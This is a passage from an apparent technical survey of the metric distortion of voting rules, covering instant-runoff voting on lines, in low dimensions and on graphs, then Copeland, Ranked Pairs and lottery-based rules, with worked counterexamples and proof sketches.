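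With these distances, a much smaller tree is enough to push the distortion above 3. Let the root have three middle nodes with three leaves each, which makes 14 candidates including the hub. There are 16 voters, with one for each leaf, one for each middle node, and four for the root. After the hub and the leaves are eliminated, each middle node has four votes, the same as the root, and the middle nodes are eliminated next. The root's social cost is 9 × 2.5 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 35.5, and the hub's is 9 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 11.5. The ratio is 3.09, so with 14 candidates IRV already has higher distortion than the best deterministic rules.

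## Instant-runoff voting on a line, in few dimensions and on graphs

The trees that make IRV elect a poor candidate need a space where many points can be close to a hub but far from one another. In the four-layer tree, 432 leaves are all 1 away from the hub and 2 away from one another. In a plane, only two leaves would fit, because two points at distance 1 from the hub are 2 apart only if they lie on directly opposite sides of it. Six would fit if they only had to be at least 1 apart.

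The tree construction works only if the hub's neighbours support many different candidates and a voter whose favourite is eliminated has no other candidate nearby. In a plane, many candidates near one point are also near each other, so IRV usually transfers her vote to a good replacement.

### Measuring the room in a space

Anagnostides and colleagues measure the dimension of a metric space by its *doubling dimension*. A ball is the set of all points within some distance, its radius, of a centre. The doubling dimension is log₂ λ, where λ is the smallest number such that λ balls of half the radius can cover any ball.

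- On a line, a ball is an interval, and two intervals of half the length cover it. The dimension is 1.
- In a plane, covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius. The dimension is log₂ 7, about 2.8.
- In the four-layer tree, the ball of radius 1 around the hub contains 433 nodes, and a ball of radius 1/2 contains only one. The whole tree has 596 nodes, so λ is between 433 and 596, and the dimension is about 9.

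### At most 15 on a line

For voters and candidates on a line, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that IRV has distortion at most 15, however many candidates run. Let W be the winner, X the best candidate, D the distance between them and r = D/7. Consider the four open intervals centred at X with radii r, 3r, 5r and 7r. W is an endpoint of the largest, so it lies outside all four. A voter is *near* if she is less than r from X. Suppose more than half the voters are near.

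1. When the last candidate in one interval goes out, the next interval still contains a candidate. Otherwise every near voter would support that last candidate, who would have a majority and could not go out.
2. Once the smallest interval has no candidates left, near voters can support only two people, the nearest candidate on the left and the nearest on the right. If both are less than 3r from X, one of them has more than a quarter of all votes. Call this candidate a.
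3. If only one of the two is less than 3r from X, call that one a. Just before the smallest interval emptied, its last candidate c and a shared all the near votes. At least five candidates were still in the race, so c had at most 20% of the votes and a had more than 30%.
4. When a goes out, W is still in the race, and so is some candidate between 5r and 7r from X. Each of them has at least as many votes as a, so more than a quarter. But every near voter prefers a to both of them. All their votes must come from the other voters, who make up less than half of the electorate, which is a contradiction.

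So at least half the voters are at distance at least r from X. As in the proof for arbitrary spaces, the ratio is then at most 1 + 2D/r, which is 15 here.

The line helps in steps 2 and 3 because votes can leave the middle in only two directions. The constant in the proof is not optimized. The three-candidate centre squeeze gives a ratio of 3, so the distortion on a line is between 3 and 15.

The restriction does not lower the distortion of plurality, Borda, veto or k-approval, because their worst instances fit on a line. With nine candidates on a line, plurality can have a ratio of 17, which IRV cannot reach on a line with any number of candidates. Copeland's bad instance fits in a plane but not on a line, because on a line Copeland elects the candidate nearest the median voter. At least half the voters prefer that candidate to any given rival, so the ratio is at most 3.

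### More dimensions

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that IRV's distortion in a space of doubling dimension d is at most of order d·log log m. Their proof again follows the near voters and covers them with balls of radius r/H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

While many candidates remain, a voter whose favourite is eliminated usually shares a small ball with a supporter of another candidate, so she can switch to that candidate at little extra distance. Some balls contain only supporters of the eliminated candidate, but these hold so few voters that the proof can drop them. The total movement is then only a constant multiple of r, whereas in a general space it can be of order H.

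When few candidates remain, the proof counts them ring by ring around X, as in the previous section. They can fill only about d·log log m rings.

The theorem is asymptotic and is not useful for elections of ordinary size. For a thousand candidates in the plane, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 200, while the same paper's bound for arbitrary spaces is about 65. The bound for the plane is smaller only above about 200 trillion candidates.

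For a lower bound, Anagnostides and colleagues adjust the tree of Skowron and Elkind. From the bottom up, its nodes have 2, 6, 14, 30, … children, and all leftover candidates are at the hub. No voter ranks these extra candidates first, so they are eliminated immediately. The number of candidates can therefore grow while the dimension d stays fixed at the order of the logarithm of the number of leaves. The distortion is at least of order √d.

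The tree with h² children per node from the previous section gives a stronger lower bound. Its dimension is of order h·log h and its ratio is more than (h − 1)/2, so the distortion in d dimensions is at least of order d/log d. This calculation is also unpublished.

Anagnostides and colleagues conjecture that the distortion is at most of order d, whatever the number of candidates. They prove this for the line. No publication up to December 2026 appears to prove or refute the conjecture in general. Even for the plane, the known upper bound grows with the number of candidates.

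### Exclusion zones

In *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025) fix the voters' positions, so the designer of an instance can choose only the candidates' positions. An *exclusion zone* is a set of positions such that, whenever at least one candidate is in it, the winner is also in it, however ties are broken.

*The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2023), by the same three authors, had already shown that the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 is an exclusion zone of IRV when voters are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose that only one candidate c is left in the zone.

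- If c has rivals on both sides, let the nearest be at l < 1/6 and t > 5/6. Then c gets all votes between the two midpoints, a share of (t − l)/2, which is more than 1/3. Someone else has less than a third, so c does not go out.
- If all of c's rivals are on one side, the midpoint between c and the nearest is on their side of 1/2, so c has a majority.

Either way c survives every round and wins.

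A centre squeeze shows that no smaller zone exists. With candidates at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, each gets a third of the votes. If the tie-breaking rule eliminates the candidate at 1/2, one of the others wins. The average distance from the voters is 13/36 for the winner and 1/4 for the candidate at 1/2, a ratio of 13/9, or about 1.44.

IRV can do no worse with these voters. If some candidate stands in the zone, the winner's average distance is at most 13/36, and no position has an average below 1/4, so the ratio is at most 13/9, about 1.44. If no candidate stands in the zone, every candidate's average is between 13/36 and 1/2, so the ratio is at most 18/13, about 1.38.

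Under plurality, an extreme candidate can win even when another candidate is at the centre. For example, if voters are spread uniformly over [0, 1] and eleven candidates stand at 0.05, 0.14, 0.23 and so on up to 0.95, the two outermost get 9.5% of the votes each and the other nine get 9% each. The winner's average distance from the voters is 0.4525, which is 1.81 times that of the candidate at the centre.

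An exclusion zone thus limits where the designer can put a poor winner once a good candidate stands inside it. But Tomlinson and colleagues prove that IRV has no zone smaller than the whole space when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, or over a box in more dimensions. Their proof builds a chain of elections in which the winner of each loses the next. The candidate at the centre loses the first election, and a candidate at a corner wins the last.

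The lack of a zone doesn't imply high distortion. Cutting a box in half along every dimension gives half-size copies that all have the original centre as a corner, so the average distance to a corner of the whole box is exactly twice the average distance to its centre. A corner is the worst position for a candidate and the centre is the best, so no rule can have distortion above 2 when voters are spread evenly over the box.

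Tomlinson and colleagues also examine networks, where each person prefers candidates who are fewer links away. In 33 of 56 school friendship networks, they found probable zones that hold in nearly all elections. These zones covered 95% of the network on average, so the people they exclude are mostly on the fringe.

### One voter at every vertex

In *Instant Runoff Voting on Graphs*, Birmpas, Chionas and colleagues (2026) study exclusion zones and distortion on graphs. Every vertex holds exactly one voter, and some vertices also hold a candidate. Distances are counted in edges, as in the tree of the previous section. Each candidate has a fixed, known number that is used to break all ties. A voter equally far from two candidates ranks the one with the smaller number higher. If candidates tie for last place, the one with the largest number is eliminated.

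Their instance for a path has nine vertices in a row. Candidate 1 is at the left end, candidate 2 at the right end and candidate 3 in the middle:

| Voter | Distance to 1 | Distance to 2 | Distance to 3 | First vote | Vote after 3 goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
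| 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Social cost | 36 | 36 | 20 | | |

Voters 3 and 7 are each equally far from the middle candidate and an end candidate, and breaking ties by candidate number gives both votes to the end candidates. All three candidates then have three votes, and the tie-break eliminates candidate 3, the middle one. Candidate 1 wins by five votes to four, and the ratio is 36/20 = 1.8.

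The instance depends on how the candidates are numbered. If the middle candidate had the smallest number, voters 3 and 7 would both support that candidate, who would start with five votes and win. If the middle candidate had the second number, only one of those voters would support that candidate. The first count would be 3, 4 and 2, and the middle candidate would win the next round by six votes to three. If ties could be broken separately for each voter and each round, the designer wouldn't have to choose the numbering carefully.

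No rule can have a higher ratio on nine vertices, since the ends are the worst positions and the middle is the best. On a path with n vertices, n odd, the worst possible ratio is 2n/(n + 1), always below 2. But the squeeze fails on eleven vertices, where the middle candidate gets five votes and the candidates at the ends get three each. Very long paths resemble an evenly filled interval, so the largest ratio for IRV falls towards 13/9.

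Birmpas and colleagues prove these bounds for IRV:

| Graph | Distortion at least | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | 1.8 | 2 |
| Bistars | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Perfect binary trees | about 1.7 | 3 |
| All graphs | order √(log m) | order log m |

A *bistar* has two joined hubs with equally many leaves. Suppose there are 100 voters, one at each vertex, with one candidate at the left hub and the other at a leaf on the right. Of the 50 voters on the right, 49 are equally far from both candidates. If ties go to the candidate with the smaller number, and that is the leaf candidate, all 49 vote for her. The count is then 50 to 50, and the hub candidate is eliminated. The winner's total distance to the voters is 246, compared with 148 for the hub candidate, a ratio of about 1.66.

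This election also shows how a fixed tie-breaking order can protect a rule. Suppose a rule breaks ties in favor of the higher-numbered candidate. To make the leaf candidate win, the designer must give her the higher number, but then the 49 undecided voters support the hub candidate and the vote is no longer tied.

A perfect binary tree of height 3 has 15 vertices. Put a candidate at the root and one in each of the four pairs of sibling leaves. Each leaf candidate has three votes, from her own vertex, her sibling and her parent. The root also has three, from itself and its two children. If the root has the largest number, it goes out and a leaf wins. The cost is 57 for a leaf and 34 for the root, a ratio of 1.68. (Birmpas and colleagues count 58 for the leaf.)

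Taller trees close the gap in the table. The same tie occurs at every odd height h = 2k + 1, with one leaf candidate below each vertex at depth k + 1. If the root's cost is R, a leaf's cost is 2R − (2^(h+1) − h − 2). The ratio of leaf cost to root cost is 459/258, or 1.78, for height 5 and 1.88 for height 9, and it approaches 2 from below as the height grows. Because the root is the best position and a leaf the worst, IRV has distortion exactly 2 on perfect binary trees, and no other rule can have higher distortion there. This calculation is not in the paper.

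### Getting the lost freedom back

On a path, a bistar or a binary tree, the designer cannot gather most of the voters at X. On general graphs this is possible, because many leaves can be attached to one vertex. Birmpas and colleagues use such leaves to fit Skowron and Elkind's tree into their own model. Where several voters shared a node, all but one move to new leaves attached to it, so each voter who moves is 1 farther from every candidate. In the four-layer tree, with a voter added at the hub as the model requires, the costs are 1,749 and 1,169, so the ratio falls only from 1.53 to 1.50.

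Birmpas and colleagues also prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 1.5 on all graphs. Attaching leaves to a path raises this bound to 3. Suppose a path has 200 vertices, with X at one end and W at the other, and 100,000 leaves are attached to X and 100,000 to the first vertex past the middle on W's side. Each candidate then has 100,100 supporters, and no voter is equally far from both.

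| Voters | Number | Total distance to X | Total distance to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at X | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Leaves past the middle | 100,000 | 10,100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Path | 200 | 19,900 | 19,900 |
| Total | 200,200 | 10,219,900 | 30,019,900 |

The ratio is 2.94 if the rule elects W. If it elects X, the designer swaps the two names. Longer paths with more leaves bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 3, and Plurality Veto guarantees a ratio of at most 3, so the bound is tight.

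The same construction can reproduce any instance without ties. It replaces distances with paths long enough that one extra step hardly matters, and attaches enough leaves that the voters along the paths hardly affect the result. IRV's distortion for m candidates is therefore the same on graphs of unrestricted shape as in arbitrary spaces. Its distortion is low on paths, bistars and binary trees because these graphs have fixed shapes, which also determine where the voters are.

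## Copeland and Ranked Pairs: using majority cycles

IRV can eliminate a candidate who would beat every rival head-to-head. Copeland and Ranked Pairs never do this, because both choose the winner from the head-to-head contests themselves. Copeland elects the candidate who wins the most contests. Ranked Pairs also uses the size of each majority:

1. List the results of all contests ("A beats B"), starting with the one that has the most votes for its winner.
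2. Go down the list and lock in each result, but skip any result that would complete a cycle with those already locked in.
3. Elect the candidate who has no locked-in defeat. There is always exactly one.

The second step is needed because there can be a *majority cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The bad instances for both rules depend on such cycles.

### Why W needs a chain back to X

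A ratio above 3 requires an election in which the best candidate X beats the winner W head-to-head. X must then lose to another candidate, since both rules elect a candidate who beats everyone else whenever one exists.

If Copeland elects W even though X beats W, some candidate Y must lose to W and beat X. Otherwise X would beat W and everyone W beats, and so would have more victories than W. Ranked Pairs can skip X's victory over W only if a chain of victories already locked in leads from W to X. This chain may be longer than Copeland's two-step chain from W to Y to X, but each victory in it must have at least as many votes as X has against W.

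Real elections rarely meet these conditions. *Ranked Pairs Minimizes the p-Norm as p → ∞* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) cites an analysis of 147 American political elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. All but one had a candidate who beat every rival head-to-head. Another survey, of more than 300 elections, found such a candidate in all but two.

### Copeland with three candidates

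Anshelevich and colleagues proved that Copeland's distortion is exactly 5. The following instance gives the lower bound:

| Number of voters | Ballot | Distance to X | Distance to W | Distance to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | X, W, Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| k | Y, X, W | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | W, Y, X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Social cost | | k + 1 | 5k + 1 | 3k + 1 |

The distances pass the four-point test. The largest distance is 3, between a voter in the second row and W, and the path through X and a voter in the first row also has length 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. For the distances of 2 in the first row, the path through X and the last voter has length 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

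X beats W by 2k votes to 1, W beats Y by k + 1 to k, and Y beats X by k + 1 to k. Each candidate has one victory, and the tie-breaking rule picks W. For k = 1, this is the three-voter election of the first section, with a ratio of 3. The ratio is 51/11 (about 4.64) for k = 10 and about 4.96 for k = 100, and it approaches 5 as k grows.

A different tie-breaking rule would not help Copeland. Goel and colleagues, crediting Reyna Hulett, point out that the three candidates are indistinguishable if a rule uses only who beats whom. The designer can therefore give the role of W to whichever candidate the rule elects. So every deterministic rule that uses only the winners of the contests has distortion at least 5.

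We can also make W the only Copeland winner by replacing Y with three candidates, Y1, Y2 and Y3, at the same point. With k = 10 there are 21 voters. If seven of them rank the three in the order Y1, Y2, Y3, seven in the order Y2, Y3, Y1 and seven in the order Y3, Y1, Y2, then W beats all three, each of the three beats X and one of the others, and X beats only W. So W has 3 victories, each Y candidate has 2 and X has 1. The distances have not changed.

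The instance fits in the plane with X at (0, 0), W at (2, 0.1) and Y at (−2, 0.1). The first group of voters stands at X, very slightly towards W, and the second group stands at (−1.01, 0). The last voter must prefer both W and Y to X, which she can do from far away, for example from (0.1, 50). Her distance adds about the same amount to each candidate's total and has little effect on the ratio when the electorate is large. For k = 10,000 the ratio is about 4.9.

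### Why Copeland cannot exceed 5

Only one voter in the instance prefers W to X, so the ceiling from the first section would allow a ratio of 4k + 1, or 41 for k = 10. The chain through Y keeps the ratio much lower. At least half the voters prefer W to Y, and at least half prefer Y to X. Let A contain exactly half of the voters, all of whom prefer W to Y, and let B contain exactly half, all of whom prefer Y to X. (If the number of voters is odd, count everyone twice.)

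First, pair each voter v outside A with a voter a in A. By the triangle inequality and a's preference for W over Y,

d(v,W) ≤ d(v,X) + d(a,X) + d(a,W) ≤ d(v,X) + d(a,X) + d(a,Y)

The voters in A are no farther from W than from Y. Summing over all voters, we find that SC(W) is at most SC(X) plus twice the total distance from the voters in A to Y.

Next, we bound this distance to Y. A voter in both A and B is no farther from Y than from X. Pair each of the other voters a in A with a voter b who is in B but not in A. Then

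d(a,Y) ≤ d(a,X) + d(b,X) + d(b,Y) ≤ d(a,X) + 2·d(b,X)

The total distance from A to Y is therefore at most 2·SC(X), and SC(W) is at most 5·SC(X).

In the proof, only the voters in B but not in A count five times, so for a ratio near 5, nearly all of X's cost must come from them. In the instance, they are the k voters with the ballot Y, X, W, who contribute k of X's total cost of k + 1.

This argument is the three-candidate case of a bound by Kempe. If each candidate in a chain of ℓ candidates beats the next, the first one's cost is at most 2ℓ − 1 times the last one's. Copeland's winner always belongs to the *uncovered set*, the candidates who beat every rival either directly or through one other candidate. A chain of at most three candidates therefore links the winner to any rival, which gives a distortion of at most 5. Anshelevich and colleagues note that the same bound holds for any rule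 that elects from the uncovered set.

*Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) extends Copeland to elections whose outcome is a full ranking. The extended rule fills the positions one at a time, each with a Copeland winner, and weights each vote by how much the voter cares about that position. Its distortion is between 5 and 7. The lower bound comes from the case where voters care only about the first position and the rule is ordinary Copeland.

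### The conjecture that Ranked Pairs attains 3

Ranked Pairs does better than Copeland on the instance above. When k ≥ 2, X's victory over W has the most votes, so the rule locks it in first and W cannot win. The other two victories have equal numbers of votes, so X or Y wins depending on which one the rule processes first. The ratio for Y is (3k + 1)/(k + 1), which is below 3.

No chain of three candidates can raise the distortion of Ranked Pairs above 3. The proof uses a test that appears independently in Kempe's work and in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*. Suppose each voter v can be given a partner u so that no two voters share a partner and, for some candidate z that may depend on the pair, v likes W at least as much as z and u likes z at least as much as X. A voter may be her own partner. Then SC(W) ≤ 3·SC(X), by the same inequalities as for Plurality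 Veto, with z in place of the partner's first choice.

Let Q of the n voters prefer X to W, and let the chain run from W through Y to X. Since Ranked Pairs elected W, at least Q voters prefer W to Y and at least Q prefer Y to X. This leaves three ways of finding partners:

- A voter who prefers W to X can have any partner, with z = X.
- A voter who prefers W to Y can have a partner who prefers Y to X, with z = Y.
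- Any voter can have a partner who prefers W to X, with z = W.

At most n − Q voters rank W below both X and Y, because at least Q voters prefer W to Y. We match these voters first, choosing their partners from the n − Q voters who prefer W to X. The other voters who prefer X to W also prefer W to Y, so each of them can take any remaining partner who prefers Y to X. At least Q voters prefer Y to X, and enough of them remain after the first group is matched. The voters who prefer W to X take the partners who are left.

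Anshelevich and colleagues proved that Ranked Pairs has distortion at most 3 whenever no majority cycle contains more than four candidates. They thought there was a good chance that the same bound holds for all elections. If so, Ranked Pairs would have been the first rule known to match the lower bound for deterministic rules.

### A counterexample with five candidates

Goel and colleagues refuted the conjecture with an election that has five candidates and three kinds of ballot. The winner is c1 and the best candidate is c5:

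| Number of voters | Ballot | Distance to c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | c4, c5, c2, c3, c1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| r | c5, c3, c4, c1, c2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| r + 1 | c1, c2, c3, c4, c5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Social cost | | 11r + 2 | 9r + 2 | 7r + 2 | 5r + 2 | 3r + 2 |

Each candidate beats the next one in the list by 2r + 1 votes to r. For example, only the first group of voters prefers c2 to c1, and only the second group prefers c3 to c2. In every other contest, the higher-numbered candidate gets 2r votes, one fewer than each winner in the chain. Ranked Pairs therefore locks in the whole chain from c1 to c5 first. Every other majority result would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it. c1 wins however ties are broken, although it beats only c2.

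The ratio is (11r + 2)/(3r + 2), which equals 3 at r = 2, first exceeds 3 at r = 3, when there are ten voters, and approaches 11/3 ≈ 3.67 as r grows. Copeland does much better on this election. For r ≥ 2, c4 and c5 tie for first place with three victories each, and c4, the worse of the two, has less than 5/3 the cost of c5.

The ballots get around the limits of a short chain by dividing the voters who prefer c5 to c1. These voters, nearly two thirds of the total, reject different links in the chain between the two candidates, so each link keeps a larger majority than c5 has over c1.

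### Reaching 5 by cutting the list in three

The opposition to each link can be a much smaller share of the electorate if there are more kinds of ballot. Take t voters and the candidates c1 to c(2t+1). Voter i cuts the list after c_i and after c_(t+i), and puts the three pieces in reverse order without changing the order inside each piece. Two more voters keep the original order. For t = 3:

| Voter | Nearest piece, distance 1 | Middle piece, distance 3 | Farthest piece, distance 5 |
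|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c5, c6, c7 | c2, c3, c4 | c1 |
| 2 | c6, c7 | c3, c4, c5 | c1, c2 |
| 3 | c7 | c4, c5, c6 | c1, c2, c3 |

Voters 4 and 5 rank the candidates from c1 to c7 and are at distance 2 from all of them.

Goel and colleagues describe the ballots as coupling two rotating groups of candidates. Voters 1 to 3 rank c1, c2 and c3 in three different cyclic orders and do the same with c5, c6 and c7, while c4 is the pivot between the groups.

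Each link of the chain falls on exactly one voter's cut, so the other t + 1 voters support it. Every other pairwise result has at most t votes, because at least two voters oppose it. Ranked Pairs therefore locks in all the links first, and c1 wins regardless of how ties are broken. Yet all t voters who cut the list rank the last candidate above c1.

For any two voters who cut the list, the distances to the same candidate differ by at most 2, because the cuts put that candidate in the same piece or neighbouring pieces. All distances are at least 1, so the other two parts of any connecting path add at least 2, which covers the difference. A path through voter 4 or 5 has length at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

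This is the family of instances from the first section, in which c1 has cost 5t + 4 and the last candidate has cost t + 4. The ratio of these costs approaches 5 as t grows, but it is only 19/7 (about 2.71) at t = 3 and first exceeds 3 at t = 5, with eleven candidates.

Both cuts are necessary. Goel and colleagues also tried a single rotating group, where each voter cuts the list once and swaps the two parts. The majorities again form a cycle through all the candidates, and nearly all voters prefer the last candidate to c1, but the ratio never exceeds 3.

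### More cuts and a ratio of order √m

If one cut gives 3 and two cuts give 5, what happens with more? Kempe lets each of t voters cut a list of tB candidates every t places, which makes up to B + 1 pieces. As before, each voter reverses the order of the pieces, and their distances from her are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2B + 1. For example, with t = 4 and 16 candidates, voter 4 ranks them like this:

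- c16, at distance 1
- c12 to c15, at distance 3
- c8 to c11, at distance 5
- c4 to c7, at distance 7
- c1 to c3, at distance 9

Two more voters keep the original order and are at distance B from everyone. Each link still has only one opponent, so c1 still wins. The ratio of its cost to that of the last candidate is

(2Bt + 2B + t − 2) / (t + 2B)

For a fixed number of cuts, the ratio approaches 2B + 1 as t grows. But more cuts also add candidates and put the last two voters farther from the best candidate. Kempe balances these effects by taking B = t/2. With t = 10 and B = 5, there are 50 candidates and 12 voters. The total distance is 118 for c1 and 20 for c50, a ratio of 5.9, above Copeland's maximum. In general, the ratio is at least √(m/2), or about 0.71√m.

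The same ballots give a larger ratio if we change how many voters cast each one. We use k copies of each voter who cuts the list, but only k + 1 voters who keep the original order. Each link then has tk + 1 votes, and no result that runs backwards along the list has more than tk. For large k, the voters who keep the original order have only half their previous weight. With t = B = √m, the ratio approaches √m + 1 − 1/√m, which is 5.8 for 25 candidates. This is an unpublished calculation based on Kempe's instance.

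All these elections have the same winner under the Schulze rule, which Kempe describes as widely used in practice. The rule measures a chain by its weakest link and elects a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Here c1 has a chain to every rival in which only one kind of voter opposes each link, and no chain back to c1 is as strong.

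Kempe also proves that the distortion of both rules is at most about 2√(2m), so √m is the right order of growth. The proof distinguishes two cases:

- If at least a share 1/√(2m) of the voters prefer W to X, the ceiling from the first section is already below 2√(2m).
- If fewer do, each link in the chain from W to X has opposition below this share. Over √(m/2) consecutive links, at most half the voters oppose any link at all. The other voters prefer the first candidate in this stretch to the last. We can therefore replace each stretch by a single majority result, which leaves about √(2m) results in the chain, and the bound of 2ℓ − 1 applies.

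With many candidates, Ranked Pairs therefore has a worse guarantee than IRV, whose distortion is at most of order log m.

### How a failed proof led to the instance

Kempe found these ballots while trying to prove a better upper bound with the flows mentioned in the first section, which come from the dual of the linear program for the worst distances. One unit of flow starts at W on each voter's ballot, and all of it must reach X:

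- Moving down a ballot, from one candidate to another whom the same voter likes less, is free.
- Moving from one voter's ballot to another's, at the same candidate, adds one to the charge of both voters.
- Arriving at X adds one to the charge of the voter on whose ballot the unit arrives.

If no voter's total charge exceeds C, then SC(W) is at most C·SC(X) for every consistent metric. The Copeland proof above is such a flow. Its two pairings are the moves between ballots, and the voters in B but not in A have the highest charge, 5.

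On the ballots with reversed pieces, a unit that starts at c1 can move freely only to the end of a piece, where it must change to another voter's ballot. Since each voter cuts the list every t places, the unit has to change about B times. Everything could instead go through the two voters who prefer c1 to the last candidate, but those two would then have a charge of about t. Making B proportional to t blocks both routes, because the number of changes and the charge then both grow linearly with t.

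Kempe reports that his failed attempts to route the flow suggested that reversed blocks were the obstacle. He then found the distances essentially by solving the original linear program. The dual therefore helped him find the lower bound, although a flow alone gives only upper bounds.

### What small elections could not reveal

Ranked Pairs attains the best possible distortion of 3 in every election with at most four candidates, because no majority cycle can then contain more than four. A search through all such elections, with any number of voters, would therefore have found no counterexample to a distortion of 3. The five-candidate example is a counterexample, with a ratio that approaches 3.67. Larger elections can exceed that value, because the ratio has no upper limit as the number of candidates grows.

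*Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) also uses only five candidates to prove the lower bound of 3.1128 for all deterministic rules that use only pairwise counts.

Small cases also supported Kempe's conjecture that every profile has a candidate who passes the partner test against all rivals, which would give a deterministic rule with distortion 3. He checked it by hand for up to four candidates and by exhaustive computer search for up to seven. On this evidence alone, the conjecture looked only somewhat safer than the one about Ranked Pairs, but Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved it in 2020.

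## Rules that see only pairwise counts, and rules that use a lottery

The designer of an instance for Ranked Pairs knows who will win. A lower bound for a whole class of rules instead needs a bad election for every possible winner, and all these elections must give the rules the same input. If the rules use lotteries, the bound needs a bad metric for every lottery.

The result depends on how much the rules see. This table gives the best distortion that a rule can guarantee in elections of any size, as known in December 2026:

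| What the rule sees | Deterministic rules | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins each head-to-head contest | 5 | 4 |
| Pairwise counts | between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |
| Counts for every three candidates | between 3 and 3.8284 | 7/3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

### Biased metrics: one number per candidate

The newer lower bounds in this table use the biased metrics that already helped to place the voters in the tree for IRV. Charikar and Ramakrishnan devised them for lotteries. The number x_c of a candidate c stands for the distance between c and the best candidate X, so x_X = 0. In symbols, the distances of a voter v are:

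- d(v,X) = ½ · max (x_a − x_b), over all a and b with a = b or a above b on v's ballot
- d(v,c) = d(v,X) + min x_b, over c itself and all candidates b below c on v's ballot

Suppose the candidates are A to E, E is the best, and the numbers are 4 for A and B, 2 for C and D, and 0 for E. Take a voter with the ballot D, E, B, C, A:

| Candidate | Number | Smallest number from here down | Distance from the voter |
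|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The largest drop down her ballot is 2, from D to E or from B to C, so her distance from E is half that, or 1. B's number is 4, but she ranks B above C, so B cannot be farther from her than C is.

Both formulas are limits set by the triangle inequality. Take any consistent metric and let x_c be the distance from c to X. If v ranks a above b, then

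x_a ≤ d(v,a) + d(v,X) ≤ d(v,b) + d(v,X) ≤ x_b + 2·d(v,X)

so v is at least (x_a − x_b)/2 from X. Also, d(v,a) ≤ d(v,b) ≤ d(v,X) + x_b, so a is at most x_b farther from v than X is. A biased metric puts every voter at both limits at once. Compared with the original metric, X costs no more, and the gap between X and any other candidate is no smaller. The ratio for any candidate or lottery is therefore at least as large as before.

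The new distances form a metric. In a biased metric, no voter is closer to another candidate than to X, so a path from v to c through a candidate c' and a voter u has length at least d(v,X) + d(u,X) + d(u,c). By definition, d(u,c) = d(u,X) + x_b for some b at or below c on u's ballot, and 2·d(u,X) is at least x_c − x_b. The path's length is therefore at least d(v,X) + x_c, which is at least d(v,c).

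For five candidates and 1,000 voters, the search for the worst metric shrinks from 5,000 distances to four numbers. The simplest choice gives every candidate except X the number 2. A voter who ranks X first is then 0 from X and 2 from everyone else. Any other voter is 1 from X, 1 from the candidates she ranks above X, and 3 from those she ranks below X. This gives two formulas:

- SC(X) = the number of voters who do not rank X first
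- SC(c) = SC(X) + 2 × (the number of voters who prefer X to c)

The three-voter election in the first section and the tied two-candidate election both have exactly these distances. Charikar and Ramakrishnan call them (0,1,2,3)-metrics.

### Who wins, and by how much

The literature uses "tournament rule" both for rules that depend only on who wins each pairwise contest, such as Copeland, and for rules that also use the counts, such as Ranked Pairs and Borda. Plurality and IRV belong to neither class, since pairwise counts do not determine how many voters rank each candidate first.

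Deterministic rules that use only the winner of each pairwise contest cannot have distortion below 5, as the three-candidate cycle in the previous section showed. For lotteries, the bound is 4. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* reports that Frank and Lederer proved this bound optimal in 2025. The Copeland instance explains why the bound is 4. X beats W, whose total distance from the voters is nearly 5 times X's, and loses to Y, whose total distance is nearly 3 times X's. A lottery that elects W or Y with equal probability therefore has a ratio of nearly 4.

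A full proof uses 2h + 1 candidates arranged in a circle, each of which beats the next h. For any candidate X, let the W's be the h candidates X beats and the Y's be the other h. Suppose k voters rank X, then the W's, then the Y's, and another k rank the Y's, then X, then the W's. Within each group of voters, half use one order for the W's and one for the Y's, and the other half reverse both. X then beats every W, and all other contests are tied. A fixed number of extra voters, equally far from every candidate, can break the ties as the circle requires. With the distances of the Copeland instance, as k grows, the cost of each W approaches 5 times X's cost and the cost of each Y approaches 3 times X's cost.

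The circle looks the same from every candidate, so the designer can choose X after seeing the lottery. As X runs through all the candidates, each candidate is a W in h cases, a Y in h cases and X in one. For any lottery, the average ratio is therefore (8h + 1)/(2h + 1), and some choice of X gives a ratio at least that high. With 101 candidates, the average is 3.97.

### Lotteries based on pairwise counts

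If the rule also sees the counts, the designer has to keep them fixed. Goel and colleagues proved that lotteries based on pairwise counts cannot guarantee less than 3. Four voters and any number of candidates are enough to show why. Pick X and list the other candidates in some order:

| Voter | Ballot | Distance to X | Distance to each other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, then the list | 0 | 2 |
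| 2 | X, then the list backwards | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | the list, then X | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | the list backwards, then X | 1 | 1 |
| Social cost | | 2 | 6 |

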